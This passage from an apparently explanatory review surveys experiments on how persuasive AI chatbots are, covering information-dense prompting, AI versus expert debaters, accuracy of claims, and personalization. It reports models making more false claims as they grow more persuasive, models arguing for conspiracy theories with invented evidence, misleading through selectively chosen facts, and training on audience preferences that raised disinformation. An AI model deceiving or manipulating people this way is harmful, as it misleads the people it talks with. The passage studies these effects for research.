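- **Information:** present lots of high-quality facts and evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar or important ones, hold the view.
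- **Moral reframing:** connect the view to the person's core moral values.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from debates in the British Parliament.
- **Mega:** choose freely among all of these strategies, or use none.

The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. This difference is the 27% gain in the paper's abstract. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two prompts within each round of conversations and averaged the results, the gain was 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt gained 1.37 points over the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

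The team assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused these differences. The information prompt also made models produce more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Its lead over the older GPT-4o was largest with this prompt.

### Do the extra claims account for the extra persuasion?

Randomly assigning prompts doesn't show that the additional claims caused the gain in persuasion, because the information prompt may also have made models sound more serious or write longer replies. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each prompt in each round of conversations, then fitted a line through these averages. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

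The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, or from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. The estimate is this imprecise because each round has only eight averages, one per prompt.

To check whether giving more information explains the gains from reward modelling, the table multiplies the number of extra claims that reward modelling produced by the slope of 0.30 points per claim.

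| Models | Extra claims from reward modelling | Gain those claims imply | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | 1.15 | 0.35 pp | 2.32 pp |
| Developer post-trained models, experiment 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 pp | 0.80 pp |

Reward modelling increased both the number of claims and persuasion, which the team presents as support for the hypothesis. But if each claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion, the extra claims account for only about 15% of the gain for the Llama models and 12% for the companies' models. Most of the gain must then have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts.

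The team's broadest analysis is a two-stage regression across all the randomized conditions, each a combination of experiment, model, post-training, prompt and personalization.

1. A random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted how many claims a conversation would contain from its condition alone.
2. A linear regression predicted each person's final opinion from their first opinion, the experiment and the predicted number of claims.

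The regression uses the predicted number of claims because the actual number depends partly on the participant. A curious participant who keeps asking questions will hear more claims and may also be easier to persuade. The prediction depends only on the condition, which the team assigned at random.

The team compared three versions of the regression to express the result as a share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that initial opinions and the experiment explain 70% of the variation in final opinions. Adding the predicted number of claims raises this to 70.44%, and adding the best available prediction of each condition's persuasiveness raises it to 71%. The differences between conditions then explain one percentage point of the variation, and claims account for 0.44 of that point, or 44%.

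The real result was also 44%, and 75% for developer post-trained models alone. These percentages are shares of the differences between conditions. Differences between people are much larger and mostly reflect their initial opinions.

This analysis still shows only a correlation between the number of claims and persuasion, because the team randomized the conditions but did not vary the number of claims separately from everything else a condition changes. If prompts that produce many claims also produce clearer or longer messages, the regression attributes those effects to the claims too. The adjustment for task completion in the static-message study had a similar weakness. The abstract of the *Science* version nevertheless states as fact that the methods increased persuasion "by exploiting LLMs' ability to rapidly access and strategically deploy information" (Hackenburg and colleagues).

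If claims do matter, newer models may have an advantage. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot with the same persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message on 60 of the British issues, 2.9 times the earlier average. But that average includes very small models. The newer chatbot's conversations were also shorter, so the gap per conversation was smaller, at about 8.5 claims compared with 5.6. The researchers say the newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but they can't be certain without a controlled comparison.

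### AI against expert persuaders

People can't recall and type facts as fast as a model can, so comparing people with models is another way to study the role of information. Many of the same researchers did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three of its four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues.

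A website randomly matched each participant with an AI, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. Each pair took turns for two to ten rounds. Human persuaders could not paste text or type while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written messages but may also have slowed the persuaders down.

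The researchers recruited increasingly skilled opponents and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
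| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. For the coaching, the researchers built a tool that let the debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place.

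After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect did not rise significantly (1.0 point, −0.5 to 2.5). Of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

The second experiment also tested whether the AI's lead depended on how much it could write. In the first experiment, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers therefore created an AI constrained to match the debaters, with a target of 51 words per message and an average wait of 92 seconds.

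The wait was easy to enforce, but the models followed the word limit only loosely. The researchers solved this by changing the requested length every day:

requested length = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. To finish at the debaters' average of 51, it must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words in the rest, so 45 words becomes the new requested length.

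| Persuader in experiment 2 | Words per message | Wait before a reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Gap to unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 6.5 | about 37 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | about 4.6 | −4.1 pp |

(The debaters' claim count is calculated from the published increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.)

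The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one (2.8 to 5.5). It lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a gap of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The researchers randomly assigned participants to the constrained AI, so the constraint caused this loss. This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available. But the constraint shortened the messages, added a wait and removed two-thirds of the claims all at once, so the test can't show which of these changes mattered.

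Participants' ratings of their partners point toward information as the explanation. On 0–100 scales, the constraint lowered ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and people found the constrained AI more human. But these ratings reflect what people noticed, which may differ from what changed their minds.

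The researchers also found that, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in the average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone (0.89) and the AI groups alone (0.90). When the researchers adjusted for claims and left out the constrained AI, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

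These are correlations, so they don't show that making more claims causes more persuasion. Elite debaters make more claims than random laypeople, but they are also better at arguing. The R² of 0.89 is also based on group averages, which leave out most of the variation between individual conversations, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of the variation in who changes their mind.

The table also gives evidence against the claim-counting explanation, because the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. From the constrained to the unconstrained AI, persuasion rose by about 2.6 points per doubling of claims. If only the number of claims mattered, the debaters would be about 3.6 points behind the constrained AI at that rate. Total word count fits this comparison better, since the constrained AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation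 and the debaters roughly 280.

One comparison doesn't outweigh the other groups, and when the researchers included claims and words in the same model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. But a claim from an expert debater may persuade more than one from an AI. When the researchers included the constrained AI in their adjusted comparison, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, a difference that just missed significance (−0.1 to 3.0).

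### When the information prompt backfires

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from the two American experiments by Chen and colleagues. The researchers randomly gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt from the British experiments, and found no overall advantage for the information prompt. In Study 1, the information prompt raised the share of people supporting in-state tuition by 19.6 points, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt. It raised opposition to the minimum wage increase by 13.9 points, compared with 13.3 for the plain prompt. Study 2 had similar results.

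The results differ widely between models, which the average does not show. The table shows how much the share of people on the model's side rose with each prompt. The last column shows how much the information prompt changed the effect on average opinion, converted from the five-point scale to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change in the effect on average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
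| Claude Sonnet 4 (Study 1) | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | +2.2 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Study 1) | 16.4 points | 18.2 points | +2.9 pp |
| GPT-4.1 (Study 1) | 17.1 points | 12.7 points | −2.4 pp |
| Grok 4 (Study 1) | 14.8 points | 15.6 points | +0.8 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Study 2) | 17.4 points | 20.3 points | +3.6 pp |
| Gemini 3 (Study 2) | 15.9 points | 13.6 points | −2.3 points in the share, but +1.5 pp |
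| GPT-5 (Study 2) | 20.4 points | 11.0 points | −5.9 pp |
| Grok 4 (Study 2) | 10.4 points | 13.7 points | +4.3 pp |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in Study 2 with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt.

Judged by average opinion, which is closer to the measure in the British experiments, the information prompt helped every model except OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The other six models gained about 2.5 points on average, close to the British gain of 2.29. The disagreement between the two teams' results therefore comes mostly from the two OpenAI models. This pattern was identified only after the results were in, so it could be partly due to chance. It is also puzzling, because the information prompt had worked especially well on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

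A possible explanation is that the information prompt made GPT-5 use more facts but do less of what had otherwise made it persuasive. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations from Study 2 on ten persuasion strategies, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). As intended, the prompt raised GPT-5's rating for named sources and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8. But GPT-5 also asked people fewer questions about themselves (from 4.0 to 2.8), showed less understanding for their concerns (3.3 to 2.7) and hedged more (3.1 to 3.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same directions but by less.

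The team also found that conversations with more cited evidence did not change opinions more. Each extra step on the five-step rating for sources and numbers was associated with a change of only 0.2 points on a 0–100 scale (−0.3 to 0.7). Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, had a far stronger association, about 9.5 points per step.

As Chen and colleagues point out, this analysis is correlational, and the association may run the other way, because a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone it has already persuaded. The rating for sources also differs from a claim count. A conversation can contain dozens of checkable claims without naming a source, and most conversations with the information prompt scored near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish ten claims from forty. The randomized comparison of prompts is therefore their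 stronger evidence. It shows that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, but it doesn't show that facts are useless.

### Taking the facts away

Another way to test the hypothesis is to forbid facts and see whether persuasion falls. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. People exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for one side. The model was less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use facts and evidence. They concluded that the models persuade with relevant facts rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

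Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make the model perform worse in general. A model that has to avoid every fact may dodge direct questions or write vague replies, and the vagueness may make it less persuasive. The drop in persuasion would then be larger than the contribution facts make to persuasion in a normal conversation.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, offer a partial answer to this objection. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued against the theory, and they rated it again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

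- They told the model to inform people instead of persuading them.
- They told it to keep its replies as short as possible, which roughly halved their length.
- They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate.
- They replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person.
- They told the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning.

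Only the last change substantially reduced the effect. The other instructions did little harm, so it is less likely that any unusual instruction weakens a model. But the last change banned reasoning as well as facts, which left the model with little more than the assertion that the theory was false. The experiment shows that a model needs some facts or reasoning to change these beliefs, but not that 20 facts work better than 10.

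The result also may not carry over to politics, because an opinion on an issue like the minimum wage depends partly on values, whereas a conspiracy theory can be directly contradicted by evidence.

### Why might more claims be more persuasive?

The simplest explanation is that each new fact gives people another reason to change their minds. At least four other explanations fit some of the evidence.

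Longer messages contain more claims, so length itself might matter, but the evidence is mixed. In Study 2 by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 769, yet Claude was at least as persuasive. Costello and colleagues halved the length of replies without a substantial loss of persuasiveness, but they chose their sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. The constrained AI's messages were also more than 80% shorter than normal, a much larger cut.

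**Speed.** Instant replies may hold people's attention, and long messages in quick succession may leave them little time to think of objections. No experiment in this group varied only the response time. The constrained AI kept people talking for as many turns as the normal one, so speed did not work by prolonging conversations. If speed worked by preventing people from thinking, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but they had not when the researchers followed up months later.

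People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. If so, weak claims would help nearly as much as strong ones. Some of the evidence on whether accuracy affects persuasion fits this explanation.

**A better chance of hitting the right argument.** Perhaps most claims leave a given person cold, but one or two address what that person cares about. A persuader who makes more claims is then more likely to land on one of them. If each claim has an independent chance *q* of being the right one, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is

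1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists this explanation, the gradual build-up of reasons and the cue as possibilities that its data cannot separate. They have different implications for models that make even more claims. The next table compares two curves, with values chosen to match the constrained and unconstrained AI. In one, every doubling of claims adds 2.6 points. In the other, each claim has a 9% chance of being the right one, and hearing the right one moves a person by 14.2 points.

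| Claims per conversation | Measured effect | Steady gain per doubling | Right-argument curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 pp | 9.7 pp | 9.6 pp |
| 37 | 13.9 pp | 13.9 pp | 13.8 pp |
| 74 | – | 16.5 pp | 14.2 pp |

The two curves are nearly identical where data exist, but they differ by more than two points at 74 claims. If the right-argument curve is correct, a model that makes 37 claims has already found the right argument for nearly everyone it could persuade, so adding more claims would barely increase persuasion.

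Each additional claim seems to add less when there are already many. In the British experiments of 2024 and 2025, where the average conversation had under six claims, an extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. In the other study, constraining the AI removed about 25 claims and reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in other ways.

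Reading time may also limit how much information an AI can give. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, which doesn't leave room for many more. It could still make more claims in the same number of words, since it made one about every 52 words and the constrained AI made one about every 29. But nobody has tested whether people would take in twice as many claims at that length.

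## Do more persuasive models make less accurate claims?

In the British conversation experiments, more persuasive models usually made less accurate claims. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, the information prompt and reward modelling each made models more persuasive and raised the share of false claims. But among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. There is little sign that the false claims made the models more persuasive.

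### How the team checked 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the claims that GPT-4o had extracted to measure information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Using the average score instead gave essentially the same results.

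To test the method, the two professional fact-checkers who had counted the claims in 198 messages also scored how accurate those claims were. Their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88). The fact-checkers agreed less well with each other, at about 0.67, so the model seems to be at least as reliable as a single human fact-checker.

This test is limited, though, because the older GPT-4o wrote all 198 messages, and choosing them to be evenly spread inflates the correlation, as it did for claim counts. A correlation also can't show whether the checker is too harsh or too lenient overall, so differences in accuracy between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute level.

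Across all models and experiments, the average claim scored 77 out of 100, and 81% of claims counted as accurate.

### What raised persuasion and what lowered accuracy

The table shows how each change affected both outcomes. A negative number in the second column means a larger share of false claims.

| Change | Share of accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 → March 2025 | −12.5 points | +3.50 pp (including conversations with reward modelling) |
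| Information prompt, GPT-4o of March 2025 | −16 points (78% → 62%) | +2.29 pp (average over all models) |
| Reward modelling, Llama models | −2.2 points | +2.32 pp |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +4.9 points | +0.26 pp (not significant) |
| Ten times the compute, chat-tuned models | higher | +1.83 pp |

The first three rows show the trade-off that the paper's abstract describes, but the last two don't fit it. Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, perhaps because many of the example conversations came from the older GPT-4o, which was fairly accurate. Accuracy also rose reliably with scale among chat-tuned models.

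Among the companies' models, scale was a poor predictor of accuracy. In experiment 2, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the chat-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. Hackenburg and colleagues see a worrying decline in the accuracy of the newest and largest models.

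But GPT-4.5's much higher accuracy in experiment 3 weakens the evidence for a decline. With the information prompt, 56% of its claims were accurate in experiment 2 and 72% in experiment 3. With the other prompts, the figures were 70% and 82%. Weighting the eight prompts equally gives about 68% and 81%, and 81% matches GPT-3.5's accuracy in experiment 2. Both experiments used the same 697 issues, so either the model or the checker's ratings must have changed within a few weeks. This unexplained 13-point difference is as large as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, although the GPT-4o comparison is more reliable because it comes from a single experiment.

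The team also used machine learning to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training used. These contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. Participants in these 500 conversations therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims each, while the average participant read about one.

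### Do false claims persuade, or just come along?

Invented facts might persuade better than real ones because they can be tailored to an argument. Alternatively, a model that produces many facts may run out of those it can state reliably and start adding doubtful ones. In that case, making more claims would raise the model's persuasiveness and lower its accuracy, without the falsehoods themselves making it more persuasive.

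In experiment 2, the researchers tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the fabrication prompt lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 points and changed persuasion by −0.73 points (−1.74 to 0.28). The researchers take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product.

This is weak evidence because the instruction barely changed what the model wrote. In a conversation with 20 claims, a 2.51-point drop in accuracy turns about half a claim from true to false. Even if a false claim added twice the 0.30 points of persuasion associated with an average claim, persuasion would rise by only 0.15 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

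The team's regression covers much larger differences in accuracy. It relates the average opinion change in each randomized condition to two counts:

opinion change = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

An inaccurate claim is included in both the count of all claims and the count of inaccurate claims, so an accurate claim adds *b* points and an inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*. If inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones, *c* would be positive.

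| Conversations | Accurate claim (*b*) | Difference if inaccurate (*c*) | Inaccurate claim (*b* + *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| Experiment 1, second | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) | 0.23 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) | 0.14 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

The difference is negative in all four rounds. The first row mostly reflects the mix of models, since the smallest ones got more facts wrong and were also poor persuaders for other reasons. Experiment 3 is more informative because it compared only four strong models. In that experiment, accurate claims were associated with more persuasion and inaccurate claims added none. This is a correlation across conditions that differ in many ways, but it points against the idea that falsehoods drive the gains.

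*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in its conversations with real participants. The total number of claims also predicted a group's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). The paper suggests that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. That may be right, but the count of accurate claims depends on an extra round of error-prone ratings, which would lower its R² even if only true claims persuaded anyone.

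Accuracy might matter so little because participants in the same study apparently couldn't tell how accurate their partners were. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up." People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

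One study finds that false claims persuade as much as true ones, and the other finds that they persuade less. In either case, a model does not become more persuasive by replacing a true claim with a false one. It does become more persuasive by making more claims, and the added claims are more often wrong.

### When the conclusion itself is false

Most of the British issues were policy questions with real evidence on both sides. A model arguing for something untrue has fewer facts to work with, so staying accurate should reduce its persuasiveness more. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 American adults. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A live web check rated 91% of these theories false.

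The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows the change in belief on a 0–100 scale. There was no control group, because earlier studies with this design had found almost no change in belief without persuasion. Claims count as "false" here if they score below 40, a stricter cut-off than in the British study.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims, for | False claims, against |
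|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| As released | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| As released, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them. The instruction cut its success at spreading them by roughly two-thirds but did not significantly change its success at reducing them.

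The drop came from both non-compliance and weaker persuasion. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it should have argued for the theory, the accuracy-bound model did not, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest for the overall average to be +4.6. By this estimate, about 4 of the 7.3 points lost compared with the released model came from weaker persuasion and 3 from non-compliance. Weaker persuasion therefore mattered at least as much as non-compliance, to which Costello and colleagues largely attribute the loss.

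A model can mislead with accurate claims by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker that rates claims one by one would miss this. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the released model raised belief by 11.5 points, nearly its overall average.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models as released. The prompt allowed them to invent evidence.

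| Model arguing for the theory | Followed the instruction | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly complied, the one with the fewest false claims moved people the furthest, so making more false claims didn't guarantee more persuasion. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and their intervals overlap. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, so its result is little evidence of how persuasive an accurate model would be when arguing for a theory.

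### Training on what an audience prefers

Models could also start making false claims if developers train them to win people over, as reward modelling did on a small scale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated the pressure to do this. Two open models with 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas, which chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages, and in one variant also on the personas' reasons for their choices.

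GPT-4o checked the outputs for harmful content and found more after training in nine of ten comparisons. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained version.

Persuasiveness and inaccuracy are less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Llama's social media posts also won more often after the same training (52.4%), but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches were misleading more often after one type of training (1.4%, up from 0.9%) but didn't win more often. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

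In one check of the gains, real people compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This shows that training on simulated customers can carry over to real ones, at least for sales. The comparison didn't separate misleading descriptions from honest ones, so it doesn't show that real people reward false claims.

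### Would training for accuracy limit persuasion?

Requiring accuracy probably wouldn't limit persuasiveness much on ordinary political issues. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, or more than 15. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate, or fewer than 8. The conversations with the information prompt were more persuasive and contained about twice as many true claims. If a developer could remove only the false claims, the model would still be far more informative than with the other prompts, and the regression for experiment 3 suggests that it would lose little persuasive power.

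The chat-tuned models also show that accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together. Their accuracy grew with scale when post-training was held fixed, so the drop in accuracy in the newer GPT-4o comes from choices OpenAI made later and could presumably change. Making a model more truthful probably won't make it a weak persuader.

The conspiracy experiments show that accuracy limits persuasion when the position is false, although a model restricted to true statements still moved people a few points toward it. Accuracy training could also reduce persuasion on ordinary issues if it made models more cautious, because a model that states only what it is sure of may make fewer claims.

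None of these experiments trained a model to be both persuasive and accurate. A direct test would add a fact-checker's score to the reward model, so that it chose replies on both criteria, and compare the result with ordinary reward modelling on the same issues. Counting the true claims in each group would show whether the model had replaced its false claims with true ones or just made fewer claims.

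## Does personalization make AI more persuasive?

Personalization probably makes AI slightly more persuasive on average, but much less than many people feared. In the largest test, the British conversation experiments, models gained less than half a point when they could use data about the person to tailor their arguments. Some smaller studies have reported far bigger advantages, partly because they compared personalized AI with something other than a strong general argument.

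### Why people expected a large effect

Political campaigns call this kind of tailoring microtargeting. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, describe how language models renewed concern about microtargeting. Campaigns no longer need a writer for every audience, because a model can write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree, who would get a very different message from a 61-year-old religious conservative man who finished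 only high school. Helen Margetts said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about this ability.

Psychology gave people another reason to expect a large effect. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, a message that matches someone's personality, motivations or identity feels more relevant to them and so more easily changes their attitudes and behavior.

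But tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. The table shows two invented cases, each with equal numbers of older and younger people and two possible arguments, A and B.

| Case | Effect on older people (A / B) | Effect on younger people (A / B) | Everyone gets A | Each group gets its best argument | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 4 pp | 4 / 2 pp | 6 pp | 6 pp | 0 pp |
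| 2 | 8 / 4 pp | 2 / 4 pp | 5 pp | 6 pp | 1 pp |

If older people are easier to persuade but argument A works best for everyone, data about age is useless for choosing the message. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that politics usually works this way, with messages moving different groups in broadly similar ways. They also cite a large study that found an advantage for microtargeting, but only on some issues.

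### Studies that found an advantage

The best-known evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive comes from a debate experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 900 participants spent about ten minutes debating a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic, a side, and a human or GPT-4 opponent. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

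| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a human who had no data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of having the data. Using GPT-4 without the data multiplied the odds by 1.219, and adding the data multiplied them by an estimated 1.487, which gives a combined odds ratio of 1.81. The data alone therefore raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%.

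This second advantage is not statistically significant, although the original article reported that it was (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error and gave an interval of −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization helped GPT-4. The estimate is still large, but with only 150 debates for each type of opponent, the study was too small to distinguish a big advantage from none.

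Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported a clearer advantage for personalization. Across four studies with 1,788 people in total, messages that ChatGPT matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. The messages included advertising, political appeals and health advice, and outcomes ranged from ratings of a message to willingness to pay or donate. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, a similar advantage.

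### Studies that found little or none

Hackenburg and Margetts collected demographic and political details from 8,587 people and gave these details to GPT-4, which wrote messages of about 200 words in real time. One group got messages tailored to their own details, a second got messages tailored to false details, and a third got GPT-4's best general message. A control group provided the baseline.

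| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false details | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 pp | 8.03 pp | 6.37 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 pp | 4.21 pp | 11.94 pp |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 pp | 0.96 pp | 8.37 pp |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 pp | 0.14 pp | 1.07 pp |
| Weighted average | 4.83 pp | 3.12 pp | 6.20 pp |

The general message did better than the tailored one on three of the four issues, significantly on China and NATO. Its average advantage of 1.37 points was not significant (P = 0.226). That P-value implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailoring, so tailoring may have made GPT-4's messages slightly more persuasive, but almost certainly not by several points.

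Using more details about the reader didn't help either. Each additional detail added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and messages based on nine details did about as well as those based on one. No single detail worked better than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also predict particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Finally, post-training on human feedback may have led the model to associate each group with one typical opinion, causing it to write stereotyped messages that put off members who don't fit the stereotype.

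Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from personalization in two studies, one of 1,862 people on immigration and one of 1,819 on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. Its tailored messages drew on details such as religion, income, occupation and party, but moved people about as far as a general message did. All the approaches had effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the studies were large enough to detect differences of about two points or more.

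The British conversation experiments were big enough to detect a much smaller gain. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing:

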